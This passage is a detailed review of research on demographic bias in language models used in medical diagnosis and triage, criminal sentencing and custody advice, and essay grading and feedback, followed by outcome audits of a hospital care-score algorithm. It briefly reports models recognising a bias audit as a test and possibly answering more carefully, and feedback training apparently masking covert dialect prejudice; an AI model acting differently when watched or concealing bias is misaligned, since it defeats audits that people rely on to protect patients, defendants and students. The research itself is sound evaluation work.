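McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, tested whether ambiguity matters. Half of their 1,152 vignettes described textbook anorexia, with a patient who skips most meals, counts every calorie and still fears gaining weight despite medical warnings. The other half were vaguer. In one, a patient has lost weight and appetite after a stressful event, seems withdrawn and denies being preoccupied with food. Ten model configurations from five developers had to name a single diagnosis.

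In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost 100% of the time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed it 23.6% of the time, and the patient's identity greatly affected how often they did so.

| Patient's label | Anorexia | Depression | Odds of depression, relative to white patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% | 1 |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% | 6.09 |
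| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% | 9.57 |
| Asian | 46.4% | about 15% | 0.50 |

In McCalla and colleagues' experiment, models diagnosed depression in 62% of Black patients and 24.8% of white ones. The rate was 2.5 times as high for Black patients, a very large effect for one word in a vignette. The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely to get the diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the two rates give odds of 1.63 and 0.33. The ratio between these odds is about 5, or 6.09 after adjustment for the patient's other characteristics and for differences between models.

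The racial difference in depression diagnoses ran in opposite directions for men and women. None of the ten models diagnosed depression in a white woman in 720 attempts. Among men, the odds of a depression diagnosis were about half as high for Black patients as for white patients. The higher overall rate among Black patients therefore came entirely from Black women, about nine in ten of whom must have received the diagnosis to produce that rate. An audit that reported results by race and by sex, but not by the two combined, would have missed this and wrongly implied that Black men were diagnosed with depression more often than white men.

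These uniform results are surprising because the ten models otherwise agreed only moderately. Accidentally giving some groups different clinical wording would also produce them. McCalla and colleagues state that the text was identical, character for character, within each matched pair, and they have published all the vignettes so other researchers can check. The models are now old. They range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 and exclude GPT-5, which was already available, because the researchers had built their data collection around the previous generation.

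### Dental studies with small or no effects

*Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) used 705 dental X-rays instead of written symptoms. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assessed each X-ray with ten combinations of race and sex and two controls, for a total of 25,380 assessments. One control listed sex and race as "Not stated", and the other omitted both fields.

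All three models changed some answers when the fields contained a label. GPT-5.4 changed its stated confidence in 45.6% of comparisons, and Claude changed its diagnosis in 14.1%. These flip rates are less alarming when compared with how often answers differed between the two controls. The last column of the table shows that rate, calculated as the number of X-rays whose answers differed divided by 705.

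| Answer | Model | Changed with a label instead of "Not stated" | Changed with no fields instead of "Not stated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How invasive the treatment should be | Gemini | 3.8% | 5% |
| How invasive the treatment should be | GPT-5.4 | 8.2% | 11% |
| How invasive the treatment should be | Claude | 1.9% | 2% |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | Gemini | 5.0% | 7% |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | GPT-5.4 | 45.6% | 52% |
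| Confidence in the diagnosis | Claude | 9.7% | 9% |

Deleting two empty fields from the prompt changed the models' answers about as often as filling them in with a race and a sex. Most of the changed answers therefore show that the models are sensitive to small edits to a prompt, whatever the edits are about. Only the average gap between groups can show whether the changes favour one of them.

Those gaps were small. The largest was in Claude's prognoses, which averaged 0.055 points worse for Black patients than for white ones on a five-point scale from excellent to hopeless. Saravi and colleagues describe this as about 5.5% of one category and too small to transform individual recommendations. But the model gives only whole numbers, so the gap is equivalent to about 55 more Black patients in every 1,000 getting a prognosis one full step worse. Most patients would notice no difference, but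 the gap might matter to a company with a million users.

The choice of model affected the diagnosis far more than any demographic label did. Without any demographic information, Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82% of the X-rays, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 each diagnosed impacted teeth in over 83%. Because Saravi and colleagues did not check which model was right, they call their result "demographic-cue sensitivity" rather than clinical bias. They think the disagreement between models may be the more pressing problem.

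A smaller dental study, *Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026), tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 15 cases of gum disease, each with 42 invented patients. No patient characteristic had a significant effect after correction, even in the five cases that were deliberately ambiguous.

This is weak evidence that the models are fair, because the study was a small pilot. Each of its six ethnic groups had seven invented patients, so the ambiguous cases gave 35 answers per group from each model. If those answers were independent, comparing two groups would reliably detect only a gap of at least about 30 percentage points. Matching the cases helps somewhat, but the study would probably still miss a gap of five points. Nantakeeratipat warns that a non-significant result does not rule out bias, yet concludes that both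 models "maintain sociodemographic neutrality", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, had a similar result but a more careful conclusion. According to its abstract, reprinted by Medical Brief, race and gender had no significant effect on triage, but the data could not exclude clinically meaningful differences. The service also missed high-risk emergencies, so a tool can be unsafe for all patients even when a test finds no significant difference between groups.

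### A forced choice between two patients

Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, had a GPT-5 model choose which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as an early appointment with a specialist. They told it that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and varied eight other characteristics over 30,618 choices. The table shows a patient's estimated chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical patient from the comparison group. If the model had no preference, this chance would be 50%.

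| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| Woman | Man | 56.8% |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 47.4% |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 41.1% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |
| Friend of a hospital leader | No connection | 30.6% |
| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% |

Hospitals have often favoured wealthy and well-connected patients, but this model treated them less favourably than others. Unemployed people did slightly worse than those in hourly jobs, and very old people did worse still, so the model did not simply favour the worst-off. Training against discrimination is one possible explanation, but Gandhi and Balas say their experiment cannot identify the cause.

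The model also chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time. If the researchers had always listed the Black patient first, they would have mistaken much of this order effect for a racial preference. To avoid this, they shuffled the patients and estimated the effect of each characteristic separately for first and second place.

### Why the results differ

Researchers measure bias in different ways, so effect sizes are hard to compare. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found that studies used accuracy scores, probability indices and the share of each group in a model's output. Still, some features of the experiments seem to matter a great deal.

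Ambiguity is the best-supported explanation for why labels affect some cases more than others. Labels had almost no effect on McCalla and colleagues' clear cases and a large effect on the vague ones, and Tessler and colleagues found smaller gaps when vignettes contained clearer diagnostic information. However, whether a case is ambiguous also depends on the question being asked. The strained-back vignette describes a clear injury but gives a model little information about the patient's mental health, so a label can still affect whether the model recommends a mental health assessment. The pilot on gum disease found no effect of ambiguity, but it was too small to cast much doubt on the other two studies.

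Forced choices can turn a slight preference into a large gap. McCalla and colleagues allowed only one diagnosis and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0.1. If a model would choose depression 60% of the time and anorexia 40% at the standard temperature of 1, lowering it to 0.1 would raise the ratio between them from 1.5 to its tenth power, about 58. The model would then answer "depression" 98% of the time. If a different label for the patient's identity reversed the original preference to 40–60, that rate would drop to 2%. A 20-point change in the model's preference would therefore produce a 96-point gap in its answers.

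McCalla and colleagues accept that the format may exaggerate the differences but think it unlikely to explain their direction, because both patients in a pair faced the same restriction. They add that automated intake systems and triage chatbots often must choose a single category. Gandhi and Balas also expect that their design overstates the real effect. When two patients are equally deserving, the fairest answer might be to draw lots or ask a doctor. Their model could do neither, so any irrelevant detail could break the tie.

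The way a vignette conveys identity may also affect the results. Nearly all these experiments state it outright, as in "identifies as Black". This makes the cause of a gap easy to interpret, but it may also lead a model to treat race as relevant to the question, or trigger what it has learned about avoiding discrimination. Real records may indicate identity only through a name, an address, an insurance type or a patient's way of speaking. These cues could have weaker effects than stated labels, or stronger ones if they don't trigger the model's training against open discrimination. They are also harder to interpret, since a name can suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Saravi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only stated labels.

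### When a different answer is justified

When changing only the patient's identity changes a model's answer, the difference is not bias if there is a good medical reason for it. For example, a model may list pregnancy as a possible cause of abdominal pain in a young woman but not in a man.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people, which could justify some extra mental health assessments. If, for example, depression affected 10% of patients in general and 20% of unhoused patients, a model might reasonably recommend assessments twice as often for unhoused patients. Recommending six or seven times as many as physicians think necessary would be much harder to justify. Omar and colleagues similarly argue that real differences in prevalence may explain part of the gap, but that its size suggests stereotyping.

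A model's medical reason for treating a labelled patient differently needs checking against evidence about the condition concerned, even when it sounds plausible. Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labelled patient. In 30 of them, its explanation openly cited the patient's group, often on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable and that doctors overlook their problems. It withdrew 20 of those 30 recommendations when challenged. *Same child, different risk*, a study of childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four commercial LLMs repeated debunked claims about race and medicine.

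There is no medical justification for preferring one of Gandhi and Balas's patients over another, because the prompt says that their need, prognosis and expected benefit are the same. There may still be an ethical justification. Some philosophers would give priority to people from disadvantaged groups, and others would give it to the young, who have lived fewer years. A hospital could adopt either rule openly. Gandhi and Balas object that the model applied preferences that no one had chosen or could review.

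### Whether more care can be a harm

In many of the gaps found in the emergency study, disadvantaged groups received more care, which may not look like discrimination. Yashwant and colleagues define bias by who loses, so by their definition a Black patient who gets a faster appointment has not suffered from it. If doctors tend to underestimate a group's pain or illness, a model that overestimates them might improve that group's care.

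But unnecessary care can do harm. Invasive procedures carry risks, a needless admission can be expensive, and extra patients in the urgent queue delay others. A mental health referral can also distract from the real problem. In one of Omar and colleagues' examples, a 70-year-old has severe chest pain spreading to the back, which may signal a tear in the body's main artery. At least five models added a mental health assessment if the patient was Black, unhoused or gay. If a doctor takes that as a hint that the pain is psychological, the patient could die. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* says more generally that triage and early tests are critical to reaching the right diagnosis.

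A matched-input test doesn't by itself show which patient got the right answer, so it can't establish whether a gap is harmful. If a model orders scans for 40% of rich patients and 30% of poor ones, it may be ordering too few for the poor or too many for the rich. To tell which, researchers need an independent standard, such as the physicians' judgments in the published emergency study. The dental study had no such standard for treatment or prognosis, so its cautious wording about harm seems right.

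### From vignettes to real patients

These experiments show that an identity label can change a model's answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how often patients suffer as a result. A doctor may ignore the answer, ask further questions or never mention the patient's race to the model. The hospital may also use a different prompt, a newer model or several models together.

The cases are artificial. Omar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the vignettes for their earlier run, so they excluded it from testing. Two physicians checked 200 of the 500 vignettes and revised fewer than 5%. GPT-4o helped McCalla and colleagues draft their vignettes, and they also tested it. They say they revised and validated the text themselves and assembled the final versions with a script, but they cannot fully rule out that the familiar style affected the results.

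Tests that record only a short answer, such as a diagnosis, can also miss problems that appear when a model writes freely. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models* asked GPT-3.5 for full medical reports on 200 patients, varying only their race. In 16 cases the model distorted the patient's history, for instance by inventing a safari trip to South Africa for Black men. When Liu and colleagues asked models to invent teaching cases without specifying the patient's identity, one model made 79% of its patients with high blood pressure male, compared with 42% in national data.

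The researchers mostly agree about these limits. According to Mount Sinai, the emergency study's team calls its findings a snapshot and plans to simulate longer consultations and test models in hospital pilots. Ranji argues in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* that the decisive test of diagnostic tools for patients will be their performance in real triage, where human clinicians still have the advantage.

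A hospital could make the test more realistic by running it on its own tool. It could take a few hundred past records, remove names and other identifying details, and insert different identities into the prompt its staff use. It should run each version several times, include a harmless format change as a second control, and have doctors who cannot see the identity labels judge the cases where the answers differ. This would show how the tool responds to the kind of patients the hospital treats, though not what staff do with the advice.

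## Experiments that change only the defendant's or the student's identity

A patient's age or sex can be a good medical reason for a different answer, so people often disagree about whether a gap found by a matched-input test in medicine is justified. Criminal law leaves less room for disagreement because it determines which facts may affect a sentence. If a researcher changes only the defendant's ethnicity and a model consistently gives a longer sentence, the model is biased. School essays are harder to judge because teachers can disagree about how much style should affect a mark and whether comments should depend on who the student is.

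### Chinese criminal cases with one detail changed

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had 16 LLMs sentence defendants in real Chinese criminal cases. They relied mostly on legal experts' notes to find the sentences in 1,100 judgments that revealed facts such as the defendant's sex or education, then rewrote only those sentences. Varying 65 attributes, with 161 possible values in total, produced 177,100 versions.

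| | Facts about people | Other facts |
|---|---|---|
| The crime | Defendant's sex, ethnicity, education and age; victim's age | Date, time and place |
| The trial | Judge's age; defence lawyer's sex | Level of the court; whether the trial was public or broadcast online |

Some of these attributes can be legally relevant to particular crimes, as a defendant's occupation may be in a bribery case. Hu and colleagues therefore excluded some crimes from the tests of some attributes.

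Their first measure, inconsistency, is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when an attribute is changed. It averaged more than 15% at temperature 0, the least random setting. Some of those changes probably have nothing to do with the attribute, because models can answer an identical prompt differently even at temperature 0, and the measure does not subtract this background rate.

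To measure bias, Hu and colleagues tested whether each attribute consistently lengthened or shortened sentences, comparing each case only with other versions of itself. They tested 96 attribute values per model, so at a 10% significance threshold a fair model would produce about ten significant results by chance and would be unlikely to produce 16 or more. Fourteen of the 15 models in the main run had 16 or more. But the test counts biases and doesn't measure their size, so a model that adds a week to sentences can look as bad as one that adds a year.

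The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the model's sentence with the one the court gave. Suppose the court gave a man and a woman 150 months each. If a model gives him 100 and her 200, it is biased, but its error is 50 months for both. If it gives him 150 and her 200, it is both biased and less accurate for women. Again, 14 of the 15 models had significant imbalances. This measure treats the court's sentence as correct, which is a weakness if the judges were biased.

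The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, and the victim's age in only one. Where the defendant's sex mattered, models were generally more lenient to women. Where household registration mattered, they tended to give rural defendants longer sentences than urban defendants. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also showed more bias, which suggests that they had learned both good and bad patterns from the courts' decisions.

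Models with more erratic answers had fewer significant biases. A second possible reason for that link is that random variation makes any effect harder to detect, so an erratic model may only look fairer. All the models were also poor at sentencing, missing the real sentence by an average of 65 months, or 219% of its length. Since an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, many of their sentences must have been far too long. Larger and newer models were no fairer, although most of those tested were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering.

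### Custody advice for Czech parents

People without a lawyer may ask a chatbot what to expect in court. In *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), Harašta, Vašina and colleagues gave four models a Czech divorce case and asked how the parents should share the care of their children. They called the parents Adam and Eve in one version and Parent1 and Parent2 in the other. Each time, one parent had one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence towards the children. They ran each combination 20 times and got 2,494 usable answers.

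The fair comparison is between Eve and Parent2, who had the same history. Eve and Adam differed in more than name, because Eve had taken parental leave and earned less. The table shows how much more or less of the children's time a parent with a problem received when the model was given the parent's name.

| Model | Adam compared with Parent1 | Eve compared with Parent2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −1.5 points | +3.6 points |
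| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.8 points | +2.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

Harašta and colleagues conclude that all four models favoured Eve over the neutral baseline, but Llama did not. They ran no significance tests, so the gaps of two or three points may be noise.

Haiku's gap is much larger, but it comes entirely from four of the nine problems and looks suspicious. When Parent2 repeatedly hurt the children, Haiku gave that parent 3% of the time on average, but it gave Eve 67%. For violence towards the other parent, the figures were 30% and 68%. An ordinary preference for mothers would not explain giving a violent parent two-thirds of the time. The results would look much like this if Haiku had sometimes reported Adam's share instead of Eve's. For most runs, Harašta and colleagues kept only the extracted figures, so this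 explanation can't be checked against the full answers.

Even if the models do favor mothers, they could be correctly forecasting what courts decide. Czech law treats parents alike, but courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012. A model predicting a judge's decision could reasonably give Eve more time, but a model applying the statute should not. Applying the statute is the more natural reading of the task, since the prompt told the models to apply Czech law. The difference matters because a discouraging forecast may persuade a father not to go to court.

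### Assisting Korean judges

Judges are more likely to ask a model for a summary than for advice on what sentence to impose. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) is a set of 1,414 true-or-false questions covering four such supporting tasks: summarising judgments, finding precedents, identifying legal issues and analysing evidence. Its bias test changes a person's gender, nationality, region or social class in a document where the change makes no legal difference, and the model judges the same statement against both versions.

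The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. On the bias questions, the best of the 13 models, GPT-5.4, scored 0.85 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.43. The top four models did worse on changes of gender than on other changes. The scores measure correct answers rather than flip rates, so a model that gets both versions wrong scores badly even though it treats the two people alike.

Omissions were a bigger problem. When a statement left out something legally essential, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.53 at noticing the omission, and no model scored above 0.61. A judge who relies on an incomplete summary could treat either party unfairly, regardless of identity.

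### A defendant's dialect

A defendant's dialect can also suggest their race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". In a mock trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English and, in murder cases, to choose the death penalty for them. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) later adapted the mock trial for its own test of racial bias.

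When Hofmann and colleagues asked the models openly about African Americans, their descriptions were much more favourable. The gap was widest in models trained on human feedback, so this training seemed to hide the prejudice without removing it. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models were not simply reacting to non-standard writing. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

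In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The researchers measured effect size with Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

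All three models rated the African American English tweets as less articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. When DeepSeek was given both tweets of a pair together, its average d across the traits rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in side-by-side comparisons widened the gap further for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. Hofmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that models are more favourable when race is explicit, though naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race.

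Models differ in which dialect they favor. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had models choose how to continue a text written in African American English. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, whereas Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time.

Names may have weaker effects than dialect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, although the method detected gaps that the researchers had planted. However, the models almost always identified a transparent audit as a test, so their answers may have been more careful than they would be for real applicants. Neither this experiment nor Kondapally and colleagues' ratings of tweets involved verdicts,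 so neither shows whether newer models would still convict more speakers of African American English.

### Marks that depend on writing style

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the way a student writes affects the mark. They wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three more versions of every answer, one with grammar mistakes, one with slang and one with phrasing typical of a non-native speaker. In one mathematics answer, "subtract 5 from both sides" became "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

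Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked the 60 original and 180 altered answers out of ten. Despite instructions in the prompt not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or style, they did so in essays.

| Change to the essay | Llama: points lost (d) | Qwen: points lost (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 (4.25) | 1.20 (2.29) |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 (2.30) | 0.90 (2.92) |
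| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 (1.19) | 0.30 (0.64) |

The d of 4.25 is enormous, but it reflects the consistency of the penalty more than its size. Dividing 1.90 by 4.25 gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, so almost every informal essay must have lost about two points. A student who writes informally would keep losing those points, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out over a year.

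Only one of the 12 comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant, with Qwen taking off 0.4 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A grader can recognise a correct equation in any style, but has to judge an argument's quality through its wording.

In the essay study, the researchers wrote both versions themselves, and no independent teacher checked that the arguments were equally good. Slang can replace a precise claim with a vague one, so part of the penalty may have been deserved. The study also used only 20 essays and two models.

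### Comments that depend on who the student is

Students also learn from the comments on their essays, and changing a single word in the prompt can change those comments. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) gave ChatGPT the same third-grader's story twice, describing the child once as white and once as Black. The story scored one out of two, with feedback that it showed "some attempt to convey the story", when the child was described as white, and zero, with feedback about "significant issues with spelling, grammar, punctuation", when the child was described as Black. This is a single pair, and ChatGPT's responses might have varied as much if Hardy had sent the first prompt twice, but Hardy points out that a teacher may well ask only once.

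Tan, Phalen and Demszky (*Marked Pedagogies*, 2026) looked for such differences in comments on 600 essays by eighth-graders. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models commented on each essay several times, with different descriptions of the student or none. For each description, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments from those for a contrasting student. They then calculated those words' share of the comments, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

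| Description of the student | Share without a description | Share with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Has a learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Does not meet standards | 10.6% | 13.0% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |

Comments for Black students contained more words such as "powerful" and "experience", while comments for white students more often mentioned evidence and claims. English language learners got more corrections of spelling and tense and less feedback on their arguments. Students with disabilities got more encouragement and simpler suggestions. Tan and colleagues link these differences to research on human teachers, who sometimes overpraise minority students and hold back criticism for fear of seeming racist.

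Some caution is needed with the percentages. Tan and colleagues chose the 20 words because they were more common with that description, then measured their shares in the same comments, so the shares were bound to rise. The word lists for race and sex were also unstable, with only 24–38% of the words matching between the two essay topics, compared with 63–72% for learning needs and motivation. Names alone, such as Lakisha or Juan, had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

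Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, changed the essay instead of the description. They swapped gendered words in 600 student essays so that, for example, a woman late for work became a man. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, commented on both versions. The researchers converted the comments into lists of numbers that represent meaning and measured how far apart the lists for the two versions were.

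Changing male words to female ones in the essays shifted all six models' comments (d between 0.26 and 0.29). Changing female words to male ones had almost no effect. For GPT-5 mini, the shift was about 6% of the distance between two sets of comments on the same unaltered essays, so a student would be unlikely to notice it. Some of the shift may not come from gender bias, because swapping words can also introduce factual errors. One swap changed "Seagoing Cowboys", the name of a historical programme, to "Seagoing Cowgirls".

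Du and colleagues also told the models that the author was John at a boys' school or Emily at a girls' school. This had no detectable effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro or the two DeepSeek models, but d was 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. In a sample of comments, GPT-4o mini more often offered John options and gave Emily instructions. The difference was small, with supportive phrasing scoring 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for students of unstated gender. Distance in meaning between comments also doesn't show which students received more useful ones.

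### When style should count

Jadhav and colleagues told their models not to penalize writing style, so the penalties the models gave for style alone were errors. Most teachers give no such instruction, and whether a penalty is fair then depends on what the mark is meant to measure. If the task is to write a formal letter, slang shows a weakness in the skill being tested. If the task is to explain the causes of a war, a student who writes "is becoming" for "becomes" may understand those causes as well as anyone. Taking off a point for this uses fluency in English as a proxy for knowledge of history, and it will mostly penalize students who grew up with another language or dialect.

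The best argument for counting style everywhere is that readers cannot fully separate an argument from its wording, and students will need formal English later. A school can accept this and still mark argument and language separately. Students would then know what they lost points for, and an auditor could check whether style affected the mark for argument. Either way, a dialect does not justify the judgments about intelligence that Kondapally and colleagues found.

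### When adapting comments helps

A teacher who knows that a student has dyslexia may write shorter comments, and few people would call that prejudice. Tan and colleagues accept that adapting to students may be better than ignoring their differences, but they object that nobody has specified how models should adapt and that most platforms do not disclose their prompts or teaching priorities.

A useful test is whether the description of the student adds relevant information missing from the essay. An essay already contains its grammar mistakes, so a model can correct them without being told that the author is Hispanic. If it makes more corrections when given this detail, it is relying on a stereotype. A learning disability is different, because the essay may not show how much text the student can comfortably read. The disability could justify simpler wording in the comments, but it is a poor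 reason to leave out a serious problem with the argument.

This distinction won't settle every case. Extra encouragement may help an unmotivated student revise, or it may signal low expectations. Tan and colleagues counted words and did not measure whether students improved. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning students adapted or ordinary comments and comparing their next drafts. Adapting comments to race is the hardest to defend, because race predicts so little about what an individual student needs. A student who wants to write about their background can tell the teacher or the tool.

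### How far courts and schools use these systems

Schools have gone further than courts in using AI. Tan and colleagues report that US school districts are piloting Brisk, MagicSchool and Khanmigo, which can comment on student writing. Du and colleagues cite survey data from the 2023–24 school year in which one in four US teachers had used generative AI to assess student work. They also cite research suggesting that teachers tend to pass on AI comments with few changes, so a biased comment may well reach the student.

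*TriBench-Ko* cites reports that lawyers use LLMs to draft court documents and that judges are starting to use them for research and case-law analysis. None of these studies reports a court that lets an LLM decide guilt or set a sentence. American courts use risk scores, but those are different systems. The sentencing experiments therefore test a use that may never become common, while the Czech and Korean experiments are closer to what people already do.

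In nearly all the experiments, researchers tested general models with prompts they had written themselves. A school product may add its own instructions, hide the student's name or check the comments before anyone sees them, any of which could reduce the bias. It could also increase the bias by drawing on records of the student's race, disability and past marks. Tan and colleagues warn that a tool connected to a school's learning management system can do this automatically, even if the teacher enters nothing about the student.

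## Studies of real decisions in hospitals, courts and schools

### How an outcome audit works

In an outcome audit, a researcher obtains the scores a working system gave to real people, finds out what happened to them afterwards, and compares outcomes between groups with the same score. If Black and white patients who scored 80 are equally ill a year later, a score of 80 means the same thing for both groups. If the Black patients are sicker, the score understates their needs, and the researcher looks for the cause in the system's inputs, its training data or the quantity it predicts.

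With R for the score and Y for the outcome, the test is whether the average of Y at each value of R is the same in both groups:

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

This tests calibration, the property that COMPAS's developer claimed for its scores. A score can pass the test for one choice of the outcome Y and fail it for another.

### A care score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the best-known outcome audit, covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital used a commercial score to choose patients for a care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above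 the 55th percentile. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia. Using earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that a difference in diabetes severity this large implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

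The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who chose cost as the outcome would have found little wrong.

Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or receive worse treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black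 patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

In the study's simulation, removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It relied on illnesses recorded during the year the tool was meant to predict, information that would not be available in advance. It also never brought in sick white patients from below the threshold. The 46.5% figure therefore probably overstates how much a better tool could change the selection.

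### Changing what the tool predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained a more realistic estimate by training three models of their own. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients with the top 3% of scores from each model, among people whose records the researchers had not used for training.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic illnesses |
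|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, which was the programme's purpose. A hospital that mainly wants to save money also has a reason not to target total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management programmes work by preventing emergencies, while spending on routine care goes up. Avoidable cost is therefore closer to what such a hospital wants to reduce.

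Doctors could have corrected the score when they decided whom to enrol, but they changed the result little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their p-value for this difference is 0.83, so it may be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score level would have raised the share of Black patients to 26.9%.

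The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the system unchanged. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is good evidence that the target caused most of the bias, although the trial used past data and does not show how many hospitals later received the improved version.

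### How much has changed since 2019

Obermeyer told TIME that he and his colleagues had worked with some of the developers and "undid a lot of that bias". In his testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but he did not say how many tools still predict cost. In June 2026, he discussed how far the industry had come in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from KFF, a health policy organisation.

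In the testimony, Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare should pay for an AI tool only if its developer states exactly what the tool predicts. Companies could then no longer sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs", as many did at the time. Payment would also require a test of the tool's accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups. The test requires no access to the tool's internals, so developers could keep their trade secrets. Obermeyer discloses that he has a stake in the idea because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that offers these tests free with philanthropic funding.

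### Why both sides of the COMPAS dispute could be right

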